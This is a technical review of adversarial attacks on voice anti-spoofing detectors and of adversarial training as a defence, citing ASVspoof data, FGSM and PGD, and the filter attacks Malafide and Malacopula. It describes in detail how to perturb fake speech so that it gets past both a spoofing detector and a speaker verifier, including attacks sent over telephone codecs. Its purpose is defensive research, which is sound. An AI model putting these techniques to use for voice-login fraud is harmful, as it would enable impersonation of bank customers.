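# Adversarial training of voice anti-spoofing models against adversarial spoofing attacks

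## Voice verification, spoofing detectors and adversarial examples

Voice anti-spoofing models classify recordings as live human speech or fakes. They protect services that identify people by voice, such as telephone banking. Like other neural networks, they can be fooled: altering a fake recording in the right way, sometimes too slightly for a listener to notice, can make the model accept it. The most direct attempt to fix this is adversarial training, in which the developer deliberately makes such altered recordings, labels them as fake and trains the model on them. How much protection this gives depends heavily on which alterations the developer chose and how hard anyone then tries to break the model.

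### Two models at the login

A customer who wants to log in by voice first enrols by recording a few sentences. The speaker verifier (in papers, automatic speaker verification or ASV) turns these into an embedding, a list of numbers that characterises the voice. At each login, it computes the embedding of the new recording, scores its match with the enrolled one, and accepts the login if the score is above a threshold.

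A good imitation of the customer's voice will also pass voice verification, so the system needs a second model, the spoofing detector. This model decides only whether the speech is genuine ("bona fide" in the literature), that is, from a live human speaker, regardless of whose voice it is. It is also called a countermeasure, a presentation attack detector or an audio deepfake detector. The two models usually work in cascade, and the customer gets in only if both accept.

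There is good reason to run both a verifier and a spoofing detector on the same recording. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019), which describes the database used in much of this research, plots a verifier's embeddings of genuine and replayed speech, and the two lie on top of each other. The verifier's embedding suppresses traces of the microphone, room and loudspeaker, because a customer should sound like herself on any phone. Those traces are essentially the only evidence that a recording has been replayed.

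In a replay attack, the simplest of the three kinds of spoofing, the attacker records the customer and plays the recording back. Speech synthesis produces the customer's voice from typed text. Voice conversion changes another person's speech to sound like the customer, keeping the words. *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (Khan, Malik and colleagues, 2022) also classifies the attacks by how they enter the system. Replay is a "physical access" attack because it passes through the system's microphone. Synthetic and converted speech can be used in "logical access" attacks, where an attacker injects the speech directly as a digital signal. Replay needs no technical knowledge, while the other two have traditionally needed some.

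### The equal error rate

A spoofing detector gives each recording a score, and the operator sets the threshold for accepting it. A stricter threshold accepts fewer fakes but rejects more genuine customers, so neither error rate means much without the other. The standard measure is the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

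Suppose a detector scores 100 genuine recordings and 1,000 spoofed ones, with higher scores meaning a recording is more likely to be genuine. At a low threshold, it rejects 1 genuine recording (1%) and accepts 150 spoofed ones (15%). The operator raises the threshold until the detector rejects 4 genuine recordings and accepts 40 spoofed ones. Both error rates are now 4%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 4%.

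A detector that guesses at random has an EER of 50%. An EER above 50% means that spoofed recordings tend to score higher than genuine ones. For example, the EER is 90% if the two error rates meet where the detector rejects 90 of the 100 genuine recordings and accepts 900 of the 1,000 fakes. Only an attack that has reversed the scores produces an EER this high, and swapping "accept" and "reject" would lower it to 10%.

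Some ordinary spoofing attacks raise a speaker verifier's EER above 50%. Wang and colleagues' verifier had an EER of 2.48% against human impostors who made no effort to imitate anyone. The EER rose to 64.52% against attack A16, a synthesis system that joins snippets of the target's real speech, because the fakes matched the enrolled voices better than the target speakers' own new recordings did. Yet one of the two simple baseline detectors separated A16 from genuine speech without error. Against A17, a voice conversion attack, the verifier's EER was only 3.92%, but the same baseline detector's was 19.62%. An attacker has to get past both models, so a study that measures only the detector doesn't show whether an attack would also fool the verifier. Wang and colleagues also report the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF), which penalizes the joint errors of detector and verifier, but most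 of the work on adversarial training reports EERs or accuracies of the detector alone.

The EER can understate how much an attack weakens a deployed detector. The operator of a deployed system fixes the threshold in advance, but an EER computed on attacked recordings uses a threshold chosen afterwards to make the false acceptance and false rejection rates equal. A detector with an EER of 40% under attack might therefore accept nearly every attacked recording at the threshold its operator set.

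### The 2019 data

The ASVspoof challenges, a series of community competitions, provide the common data. For the logical access part of the 2019 edition, Wang and colleagues used clean English recordings of 107 speakers and assigned each speaker to only one of three sets. The training set has 2,580 genuine and 22,800 spoofed recordings, the development set (for tuning) has 2,548 and 22,296, and the evaluation set has 7,355 and 63,882. The spoofed recordings in the training and development sets come from six attacks, A01 to A06, of which four are speech synthesis systems and two are voice conversion systems. Those in the evaluation set come from 13 other attacks, A07 to A19.

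The split is meant to test detectors on attacks they were not trained on. *Audio Anti-Spoofing Detection* (Li, Ahmadiadli and Zhang, 2024) describes all thirteen evaluation attacks as unseen, but A16 and A19 use the same algorithms as A04 and A06, so only eleven are new. The test is still hard. The baseline detector that did well on A16 had an EER of 0.43% on the development set and 9.57% on the evaluation set.

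This old dataset is still in use. *Two Views, One Truth* (2025) trains its detectors mainly on the 2019 training set and calls it a well-established benchmark. Li and colleagues point out that, unlike real telephone calls, the recordings contain no noise or variation in channel. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) found that detectors trained on the standard corpora rely heavily on the stretches without speech, and that simple changes to those stretches made some of them fail badly. Trimming the stretches reduced this dependence but worsened overall performance, and merging several datasets did not eliminate it. A detector can therefore achieve a low EER on the 2019 data while having learned rather little about speech.

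### The detectors that recur

Most experiments on adversarial training use one or more of half a dozen architectures.

The light convolutional neural network (LCNN) takes as input a spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies over time. At each stage, it compares pairs of feature maps and keeps the larger value at each position. The squeeze-and-excitation network (SENet) also works on spectrograms and learns how much weight to give each of its internal channels.

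RawNet2 takes the raw waveform instead. It was designed for speaker verification, and *End-to-end anti-spoofing with RawNet2* (Tak, Patino and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to adapt it for spoofing detection. It did worse overall than the paper's simpler baseline but much better on the difficult A17 attack. *Pushing the limits of raw waveform speaker recognition* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced RawNet3, also to recognise speakers, and others later used it to detect spoofing.

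AASIST, also a waveform model, represents an utterance as two graphs, one of frequency bands and one of moments in time, and learns which connections within and between them distinguish fake speech from real. In *AASIST*, Jung, Heo and colleagues (2021) reported an EER of 0.83% on the 2019 evaluation set for the best of three training runs, and 1.13% on average. They also retrained an earlier model of theirs with different random starting values, and its EER ranged from 1.19% to 2.06%. A difference of half a percentage point between a detector before and after adversarial training may therefore be due only to the random starting values.

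Detectors built on wav2vec 2.0 start from a large network that has already learned general features of speech from genuine, unlabelled recordings in many languages. In *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (2022), Tak, Todisco and colleagues replaced AASIST's first layer with such a network and trained the combined model on the 2019 training set. On the 2021 challenge data, which include telephone transmission effects, the EER fell from 7.65% to 0.82%. The pairing was still in use in 2026, when *SpAArSIST* described AASIST as a back end for a pretrained speech encoder.

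### Small changes that defeat good detectors

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, calculated using knowledge of a model, to make that model misclassify it. An adversarial spoofing attack is a spoofing attack changed in this way so that the detector accepts it as genuine. Attacks A01 to A19, by contrast, use no knowledge of the detector.

How the attacker finds the change depends on his access to the target model. In a white-box attack he has the model, including its gradients, which show in what direction to move each input value to increase the model's error. In a black-box attack he sees at most the model's output, which may be a score or only a yes or no. *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification* (Das, Tian and colleagues, 2020) adds an intermediate grey-box case, where the attacker knows the features the system computes but not the trained model.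 In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target builds or borrows a similar model, attacks that one, and uses the result against the target. This works to the extent that different models share the same weaknesses.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, were the first to try white-box and transfer attacks on spoofing detectors. The 2019 challenge had just ended, and *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) later reported that the top systems from the challenge's 62 teams all beat the official baselines, often by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues rebuilt two kinds of model from that challenge, a reduced SENet and the LCNN behind the best single system for logical access, which they trained in a large and a small version.

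They computed each perturbation on the log power spectrum that the detectors take as input, then turned the altered spectrum back into audio using the original recording's phase. In symbols, with x the spectrum, y its true label and θ the detector's fixed parameters, the attack looks for the change δ that solves

max Loss(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every value in the spectrum.

The bound ε is the perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues tried two standard methods: a single step along the gradient's sign, and projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps while staying within the budget. The table gives white-box EERs, in per cent, on the 2019 evaluation set.

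| Detector | No attack | Single step, ε = 1 | Many steps, ε = 0.1 | Many steps, ε = 1 | Many steps, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large LCNN (10 million parameters) | 3.9 | 36.5 | 6.3 | 54.4 | 93.1 |
| Small LCNN (0.51 million) | 6.2 | 34.7 | 17.4 | 73.6 | 89.8 |
| SENet (0.48 million) | 6.1 | 24.9 | 13.9 | 62.7 | 87.2 |

At the middle budget, the many-step attack raised all three detectors' error rates above 50%, and at the largest it almost completely reversed their scores. To check whether the changes were audible, Liu and colleagues gave five listeners 50 pairs of original and attacked recordings, made against the large LCNN at the largest budget. The listeners had to choose which recording in each pair sounded more like a reference copy, and they were right 48.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. The panel was small, but its results give no sign that the listeners could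 hear a difference.

The transfer attacks also worked in every pairing of the three models. Attacks made on the large LCNN were more effective against the two small models than attacks made on the small models were against the large LCNN. The large LCNN's attacks were also more effective against the small LCNN than against the SENet, which suggests that attacks transfer better between similar architectures. Liu and colleagues call this a black-box test, but it favored the attacker because all three detectors had the same training data and input features. A bank's detector would probably share neither with the attacker's copy.

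I would be wrong to read the 93% as the share of fakes that get through.

The reported figure is an EER, whose threshold is set after the scores are known. The attack formula also raises the detector's loss whatever the true label is. If Liu and colleagues applied it to the whole evaluation set, as their description suggests, it pushed genuine recordings towards rejection as well as fakes towards acceptance, although a real attacker controls only the fakes. Budgets from different papers are comparable only if the attacks alter the same representation, because ε = 5 on a log spectrum does not correspond to any particular ε on a waveform. These points affect the size of the effect more than its existence. Anyone who had a copy of a 2019 detector could easily fool it, but the experiment does not cover the later detectors built on wav2vec 2.0.

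### Four meanings of "adversarial training"

Liu and colleagues ended by proposing adversarial training as the next step, by which they meant training a model on inputs optimised to make it err, labelled with their true class. The developer perturbs a synthetic recording until the detector accepts it, adds it to the training set labelled "spoofed", and trains the detector until it rejects the recording. Usually the developer computes new attacks as the detector changes, because the old ones stop working.

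"Adversarial training" has other meanings in speech research. It often refers to generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce realistic data while a discriminator learns to distinguish its output from real data. The aim is normally a better generator. For example, attack A07 in the 2019 data ends with a filter trained against four discriminators to make synthetic speech sound more natural. In one overview, Das and colleagues use the term both for the defence and for nearly the opposite, training a speech synthesiser to get past a spoofing detector.

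In domain-adversarial training, a network learns features from which a second classifier cannot identify a recording's origin, such as its database or telephone codec. This is meant to help the detector cope with new recording conditions. Unlike adversarial training, it does not use inputs optimised to cause errors, so there is no particular reason to expect the detector to resist such inputs.

Finally, some researchers use "adversarial training" to mean training the attack itself. In *Malacopula*, Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024) write that fraudsters can use adversarial training to deceive a speaker verifier. Their method trains a filter that makes spoofed speech match the target's voice more closely. The verifier's parameters stay frozen, so the training does not change how vulnerable it is.

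## Choosing which attacks the detector must withstand

Before training, a developer has to choose which attacks to train on. The choice matters because resistance to one kind of alteration often fails to carry over to another. Developers usually express this choice as a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can change, what he knows about the system, how far he can distort the speech before it becomes useless to him, and how the speech reaches the system. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks along much the same lines. It also covers how widely an attacker can reuse an attack, since some perturbations work on only one recording and others on almost any.

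### Altered features and altered audio

Liu and colleagues perturbed the spectrograms fed to their detectors, not the audio. An attacker logging in to a bank can't do that, because he sends a waveform and the bank's server computes the spectrogram from it.

The attacker could turn the altered spectrogram back into sound and send that. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2021) gave two reasons why this should work badly against a spoofing detector. First, many speech synthesisers also rebuild waveforms from spectrograms, so rebuilding leaves the kind of traces that detectors learn to recognise. Second, the spectrogram holds only the strength of each frequency, not its phase (where each wave is in its cycle), so the attacker has to reuse the phase from the original recording, which no longer fits the altered spectrogram.

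Kassis and Hengartner then measured how much the rebuilding reduces the attack's success. The table gives the percentage of perturbed fakes that each detector accepted when the attacker had full access to it. "Direct" means that they fed the altered spectrogram straight into the detector, and "rebuilt" means that they turned it into audio first.

| Detector | ε = 1, direct | ε = 1, rebuilt | ε = 10, direct | ε = 10, rebuilt |
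|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 74.3 | 26.3 | 100 | 59.3 |
| Large LCNN | 51.8 | 22.6 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Small LCNN | 99.6 | 49.0 | 100 | 50.0 |

A large enough perturbation can survive the rebuilding, as the results for the large LCNN show. But such perturbations worked only on the detector they were made for. When Kassis and Hengartner sent the rebuilt audio to a different detector, trained on different data, it accepted at most 10.5% of the fakes, compared with 4.4% to 8.1% without a perturbation. At the largest perturbation budget it accepted at most 2.1%, so the perturbation made the fakes easier to catch.

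Perturbing the waveform itself avoids the problem. When Kassis and Hengartner did this with full access to each detector, every detector accepted at least 99.99% of the perturbed fakes at the smallest budget they tried. So a feature-level test exaggerates what an attack on features would achieve at a real login, and a detector that passes it may still have no resistance to altered audio.

Some developers still perturb features in training. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) perturbs its detector's input spectrogram, whereas F-SAT, an earlier method, perturbs selected frequency bands and rebuilds the waveform. The aim is to stop the detector from relying on fragile high-frequency cues. This is sensible, but developers can find out whether the detector resists waveform attacks only by testing it against them.

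An attacker who works on audio can pass all their fakes through one fixed filter, or train the synthesiser itself to get past the detector, instead of computing a new perturbation for each recording. They can also alter only the stretches without speech, which some detectors rely on. Kamel and colleagues describe a 2023 attack that did this and succeeded more than 80% of the time.

### Fooling the detector while keeping the voice

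Most research on adversarial examples asks whether one model makes a mistake. At a voice login, two models have to make one. If x is the fake recording and δ the change, the attacker gets in only if

S_verifier(x + δ) > τ_verifier and S_detector(x + δ) > τ_detector,

where S is a model's score and τ its threshold. Kassis and Hengartner add two further hurdles: a speech recogniser that checks whether the caller said the requested phrase, and a person who may listen to the recording if the customer later disputes the transaction.

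A verifier alone offers weak protection against ordinary fakes. Kassis and Hengartner's accepted 71.65% of them, while the verifier and detector together accepted at most 3.9%. The verifier helps more once the attacker alters the speech, because a change that removes the signs of synthesis may also make the voice less like the customer's. In one test, Kassis and Hengartner computed perturbations on a copied SENet and tried the altered fakes on a system with a large LCNN and a verifier. The share that passed both models fell from 22.7% at the smallest perturbation budget to 2.0% at the largest.

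They blame such failures on damage to the customer's voice. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because perturbations computed on a copied detector and a copied verifier together should preserve the voice, yet their success rate also fell, from 34.1% to 4.6%. Larger perturbations probably also fitted the copied models too closely to work on others.

The attacker may not need a copy of the detector. Kassis and Hengartner also optimised fakes only to match the customer's voice more closely, as measured by a copied verifier. Up to 93.57% of these fakes passed both models when the detector was a SENet, but at most 36.1% did with the small LCNN and 11.6% with the large one. They argue that the traces of synthesis are among the differences between a fake and the real customer, so reducing the differences reduces the traces. A developer who trains only on attacks against the detector would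 miss these fakes.

The need to preserve the customer's voice also limits how much an attacker can distort the audio. Research on images usually requires a change that people can't see, but nobody listens to an automated login, so an audible change is acceptable as long as the verifier still recognises the customer. *Proteus* (2026), an automated search for combinations of audio effects that get past a detector, therefore uses no ε and instead discards combinations that damage intelligibility or speaker identity beyond a chosen threshold. An attacker who expects a person to check the recording has to make changes that are harder to hear. Kassis and Hengartner had 20 people compare 25 fakes with their perturbed versions, and the participants told the two apart 54% of the time, not significantly better than guessing.

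### The attacker's knowledge and the telephone line

A white-box test approximates the worst case because it gives the attacker more information than a real one would normally have. Papers define weaker attackers differently. Kamel and colleagues call an attacker grey-box if they see the system's scores and black-box if they see only acceptance or rejection, whereas Das and colleagues use grey-box for an attacker who knows the features. Whether the attacker sees scores matters in practice because an operator can hide them, although hiding them does not protect against a transfer attack.

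Whether the attacker has logical or only physical access also matters. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) points out that some systems require the attacker to play audio aloud to the microphone, and Kamel and colleagues conclude that perturbations often fail in this setting. A telephone service operator can't count on this, because the attacker can place the call from a computer and feed the audio directly into the call.

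The call still alters the speech because a codec compresses it and the network loses some of the data. Kassis and Hengartner sent perturbed fakes between two distant servers using Opus, the codec in WhatsApp, with a simulated packet loss of 2%. At most 37.2% got past both models, compared with 5.8% without perturbation. The largest perturbation budget now worked best, which they attributed to the network removing part of each perturbation.

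This 37.2% and the 93.57% from the test without a telephone line come from different pairs of models, and Kassis and Hengartner also swapped the copied and target systems between the tests, so the difference doesn't show that the line blocks more than half of the attacks. Perturbations made with a small LCNN and sent to a large one succeeded more often over the network (32.2%) than without it (12.2%), with the same type of verifier. The experiment shows that perturbations can survive this codec, but it doesn't measure how much protection a telephone line gives. Other channels may disrupt attacks more. Kamel and colleagues warn that one of their own attacks, which alters frequencies people can't hear, may weaken where compression or a narrow telephone band removes those frequencies.

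### Malafide: one filter for each spoofing method

A fixed filter works like the tone controls on a stereo, strengthening some frequencies and weakening others in the same way throughout a recording. In *Malafide*, Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) fitted one filter to each spoofing method in the 2019 evaluation data to make the detector score that method's fakes as genuine. They reasoned that each method leaves its own traces, which a filter can suppress. They fitted the filters on half of the recordings and tested them on the other half. An attacker who has such a filter can apply it to any new sentence in real time.

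The table shows the highest EER, in per cent, across seven filter lengths. The wav2vec 2.0 detector is the one with AASIST as its back end.

| Filter fitted to | Tested on AASIST | Tested on RawNet2 | Tested on wav2vec 2.0 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.71 | 3.29 | 1.01 |
| AASIST | 13.87 | 23.93 | 3.63 |
| RawNet2 | 2.35 | 21.95 | 1.83 |
| wav2vec 2.0 detector | 0.23 | 12.00 | 12.30 |

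The attack worked on all three detectors when the attacker had full access to them, but it transferred unevenly between detectors. RawNet2 did slightly worse against filters fitted to AASIST than against filters fitted to RawNet2 itself, while filters fitted to the wav2vec 2.0 detector made fakes easier for AASIST to catch. Taking the highest value for each pair overstates how well the attack transfers, since an attacker without access to the target wouldn't know which filter length to use.

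Panariello and colleagues then combined each detector's scores with a verifier's and used filters of one medium length. The combined system's EER rose from 1.23% to 11.21% with AASIST and from 2.62% to 6.96% with RawNet2, but only from 1.46% to 1.57% with the wav2vec 2.0 detector. They write that this last rise was probably small because fooling the more complex detector took more distortion, which spoiled the match with the customer's voice. However, they had fitted the filters only to the detector, and they suggest that filters fitted to the verifier as well might succeed. The 1.57% is therefore weak evidence that wav2vec 2.0 detectors can withstand filters.

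Newer results are less comforting. Alavi (2026), in *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, fitted a single filter to fakes from many spoofing methods at once. The filter raised the EER of a wav2vec 2.0 detector from 0.5% to 14.0% on the 2019 data, and from 11.0% to 37.2% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real-world recordings. Alavi did not include a verifier, so some of the filtered fakes may no longer have matched the speaker.

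Alavi also compared several kinds of training data, which helps in choosing a threat model. One version of the detector trained on random filters. Another trained on eight filters that the training procedure kept adjusting to fool the current detector. A third trained on additive noise computed to fool it, which is the more common form of adversarial training. The table gives average EERs on In-the-Wild over five training runs.

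| Training | No attack | Filter attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.0 | 37.2 |
| Random filters | 13.2 | 36.7 |
| Filters adjusted to fool the detector | 13.1 | 27.8 |
| Noise computed to fool the detector | 11.5 | 44.9 |

Training on random filters hardly helped, and training on adversarial noise left the detector more vulnerable to filters than standard training did. On the 2019 data, the same noise training cut the EER under attack from 14.0% to 6.4%, so a developer who tested only on that data would have missed the problem.

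The best-supported result is that adjusted filters worked better than random ones. Alavi registered that comparison in advance, and the difference over ten runs was 8.0 percentage points. The gain over standard training is less certain because it appeared in four of five runs and was not statistically significant. The noise training used a single untuned setting, so a better version might do less harm.

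Alavi adjusted half of the filters to make fakes look genuine and half to make genuine speech look fake, but applied every filter to both kinds of recording. If only the fakes had been filtered, the detector could have learned to reject filtered audio instead of fake speech. The same precaution applies to other attacks.

An experiment by Alavi complicates the case for adversarial training. Using recordings from *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado et al., 2024), the first edition of the challenge to include adversarial attacks, Alavi chose which training checkpoint to keep based on the detector's performance on unfamiliar spoofing methods. With this rule, the standard detector had an EER of 18.3% under a filter attack, about the same as the filter-trained detector (19.5%), and made half as many errors on unfiltered speech. The comparison was exploratory and had three runs, but the rule takes little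 effort to try before anyone generates attacks.

### Malacopula: a filter aimed at the verifier

In Malacopula, Todisco and colleagues train voice-matching filters that, unlike Malafide's, are non-linear, so they can create frequencies that were not in the recording. The attacker needs a separate filter for each combination of speaker and spoofing method. Todisco and colleagues fitted the filters to one verifier, used a second to select the best ones, and tested them on a third. Error rates rose for all three verifiers, and rose most for the first.

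AASIST, however, detected the altered fakes more easily than the originals for eleven of the thirteen spoofing methods. For the other two, A13 and A14, its EER rose very slightly but stayed low. The filters also audibly degraded the speech, lowering an automatic estimate of its quality from a typical score of 3 to 4 to between 1 and 2.

This seems to contradict Kassis and Hengartner, whose fakes got past both models after being optimised only on a verifier. The two studies used different detectors, and Kassis and Hengartner kept their changes within a small budget, while Malacopula's were large enough to leave obvious traces. Todisco and colleagues tested only clean recordings, and they note that the traces resemble background or channel noise, so they might be harder to detect on a noisy line.

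Non-linear filters can still make detectors less accurate, despite AASIST's success. When Alavi attacked the standard wav2vec 2.0 detector with one, the detector's EER on the ASVspoof 5 recordings rose from 10.5% to 57.2%. A Malafide filter raised it to 47.4%.

### Twelve detectors and eight alterations

Most of these studies attack a few detectors in one or two ways. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) comp​ares twelve detectors on five datasets, using eight attacks. Six of the detectors take the waveform as input and six take a spectrogram. Four of the attacks require no knowledge of the detector: shifting the pitch, smoothing the waveform with a median filter, adding random noise, and storing the sound with fewer amplitude levels (quantisation). The other four use the detector's gradients: the single-step and many-step attacks that Liu and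 colleagues had tried, and C&W and DeepFool, which search for the smallest change that produces an error. The table gives average EERs in per cent.

| Alteration | Waveform detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 19 |
| Pitch shifting | 43 | 44 |
| Median filtering | 42 | 49 |
| Random noise | 47 | 49 |
| Quantisation | 42 | 53 |
| Single gradient step | 62 | 61 |
| Many gradient steps | 87 | 62 |
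| C&W | 47 | 60 |
| DeepFool | 47 | 57 |

The many-step attack harmed the waveform detectors by far the most, but ordinary audio processing was enough to bring both groups close to random guessing. These results are averages, and individual detectors varied widely. Median filtering raised the EER of two waveform detectors to 70% and 84%, while three others did better on filtered recordings than on unfiltered ones. A developer therefore can't safely assume that the worst attack on someone else's detector will also be the worst on their own.

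These figures are a poor guide to the risk at a voice login. Uddin and colleagues shifted the pitch by up to an octave and did not check whether a verifier would still recognise the speaker. On the ASVspoof 5 data, the average EER was already above 40% before any attack.

Some of the spectrogram results are also mathematically impossible. For one detector under pitch shifting, Uddin and colleagues report an EER of 23% and an AUC of 0.54. The AUC is the probability that a random genuine recording scores higher than a random fake. At an EER of 23%, 77% of genuine recordings score above the threshold and 77% of fakes score below it, so the AUC must be at least 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.59. Several other EER and AUC pairs have the same problem, so the right-hand column is less reliable than the left.

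Uddin and colleagues also retrained four of the better detectors on a mixture of the attacks with randomly chosen settings. After retraining, average EERs under attack were 28% for the two waveform detectors and 18% for the two spectrogram detectors, not far above their 24% and 17% on unaltered speech before retraining. They give no breakdown by attack, so the detectors may have improved greatly on some attacks and still failed on others.

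### Matching the training data to the threat

The table below pairs each threat model with the training data it requires. The pairing for filters is the only one supported by a direct comparison (Alavi's). The others are inferences from what each attack changes.

| What the attacker does | What he needs | What limits him | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbs the detector's input features | Access inside the system, which a remote attacker lacks | Budget on the features | Perturbed spectrograms, as an addition to perturbed audio and not a substitute |
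| Perturbs each waveform and sends it digitally | The detector or a copy | The verifier must still accept the voice | Perturbed audio, recomputed as the detector changes and checked with a verifier |
| Does the same over a telephone line | The detector or a copy | The change must also survive the codec and lost data | The same audio after it has passed through several codecs with packet loss |
| Passes all fakes from one spoofing method through a fixed filter | The detector or a copy, and a supply of fakes | Strong filtering spoils the voice match | Genuine and fake speech passed through filters that the developer keeps refitting to the detector |
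| Optimises fakes to match the customer's voice | A copy of a verifier and a recording of the customer | Large changes leave traces that a detector can find | Fakes optimised on several verifiers, with small and large changes |
| Alters only the stretches without speech | Many queries to the detector | The detector must rely on those stretches | Genuine and fake recordings with altered pauses |
| Applies ordinary audio effects, alone or in chains | Nothing, or queries to the detector | Intelligibility and the voice match | Genuine and fake recordings with the same effects, including chains found by search |
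| Trains the synthesiser to get past the detector | The detector or a copy, and the means to train a synthesiser | The voice match | Speech from synthesisers trained in this way |

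## Training on perturbations computed from the detector's gradients

The most common way to produce training attacks is to compute them from the detector's own gradients, as a white-box attacker would. Researchers developed the method on images, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave it the form that speech researchers later adopted.

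### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a detector's parameters θ until the average loss on the training recordings is small. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter each input before they compute the loss:

min_θ E_(x, y) [ max_(δ ∈ S) Loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is the input, y its true label, δ the alteration and S the set of alterations the attacker may make. E is the average over the data. Usually S contains every alteration that changes each input value by at most the perturbation budget ε.

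The formula nests one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem, the max, is to find the allowed alteration that most raises the loss on one recording while the detector stays fixed. Liu and colleagues were solving this problem when they attacked their three detectors. The outer problem, the min, is to adjust the detector's parameters so that the loss stays small even on those worst alterations.

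The objective is attractive because solving it would give a guarantee. If the loss is small at the true inner maximum, no alteration in S can fool the detector on that recording, however the attacker finds it. The guarantee doesn't cover alterations outside S, such as a filter that changes some values by more than ε. It also depends on finding the true maximum, which nobody can be sure of doing for a neural network, because the loss has many peaks and a gradient search climbs only one.

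Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The searches ended on different peaks, but their heights were very similar. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find alterations much more damaging than those their own search finds. However, their images were small. A handwritten digit has 784 values, while a spectrogram in Liu and colleagues' experiment has about 518,000 (863 × 600), so the conjecture needs separate testing on speech.

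### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It starts by computing the detector's loss on the recording with its true label. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally shows how the loss depends on each parameter, then shows how it depends on each input value. The attacker keeps only the sign of each of these gradients and moves every input value by the full budget in that direction:

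x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x Loss(θ, x, y))

The size of the gradient does not matter because the budget limits each value separately. If a small increase in one value raises the loss at all, the attacker does best by increasing that value as far as the budget allows. This reasoning is exact if the loss is linear in the input and approximate otherwise.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step attack, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

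x_(k+1) = clip( x_k + α · sign(∇_x Loss(θ, x_k, y)) )

After each step, the clip operation moves any value that differs from its original by more than ε back to the edge of the allowed range. The search can start from the original recording or from a random point within that range. Some attackers run the search several times from different random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

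The extra steps help because real networks are far from linear, even close to an input, so a gradient computed at the start soon becomes inaccurate. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found substantial non-linearity within small perturbations, and more of it in the FGSM direction than in random directions, although *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a single step at ε = 5 raised the detectors' EERs to only 48–52%, whereas many steps within the same limit almost reversed the scores.

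### The training loop

Adversarial training alternates between the two problems, one batch of recordings at a time:

1. Take a batch of recordings with their true labels.
2. Hold the detector's parameters fixed and run PGD on every recording in the batch.
3. Compute the loss on the altered recordings, using the original labels, and update the parameters to reduce it.
4. Move to the next batch and compute new attacks against the updated detector.

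With ten PGD steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computing.

The update in step 3 might not reduce the min-max objective, because changing the parameters also changes which alteration is worst. Mądry and colleagues justify the update with Danskin's theorem, which states that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst alteration gives a descent direction for the objective. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions, since common layers aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but in their experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

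Developers differ on whether to include unaltered data in adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on unaltered and attacked inputs equally, whereas the min-max objective uses only attacked inputs.

Training on random noise gives little or no protection against computed perturbations, although it takes much less computation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and attacked them with FGSM. The error rate under attack was 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. After training with random noise of the same maximum size, it was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. The effects of random changes to many values mostly cancel out, while an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up. Alavi's comparison of random and adjusted filters, described above, had the same outcome for speech.

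### A detector with three weights

A very small linear detector shows what this training does to the cues a model relies on. Suppose it takes three measurements of a recording, multiplies them by the weights (2, −1, 0.5), adds up the results, and labels the recording a spoof if the total is positive. A fake with measurements (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) scores

2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7,

so the detector catches it. Now let an attacker move each measurement by up to 0.25. Lowering the first and third and raising the second gives (0.05, 0.35, 0.15). The score falls by 0.25 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.875, to −0.175, and the fake passes. No other alteration within the budget would do more damage. For a linear model, the most an attacker can take off the score is always ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and FGSM finds that alteration in one step.

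A second detector with weights (2, 0, 0) gives the same fake a lower score, 0.6, but the attacker can reduce it by only 0.5, to 0.1, so the detector still catches the fake. The attacker needs a budget above 0.2 (0.7 divided by 3.5) to fool the first detector and above 0.3 (0.6 divided by 2) to fool the second.

The table breaks down the first detector's score.

| Measurement | Contribution before the attack | Contribution after the attack |
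|---|---|---|
| First (weight 2) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Second (weight −1) | −0.1 | −0.35 |
| Third (weight 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| Total | 0.7 | −0.175 |

The second measurement contributes most to the detector's failure. The third still helps slightly because its value, 0.4, is larger than the perturbation budget ε. In this setting, a measurement is worth keeping under attack only if it typically favors the correct class by more than ε.

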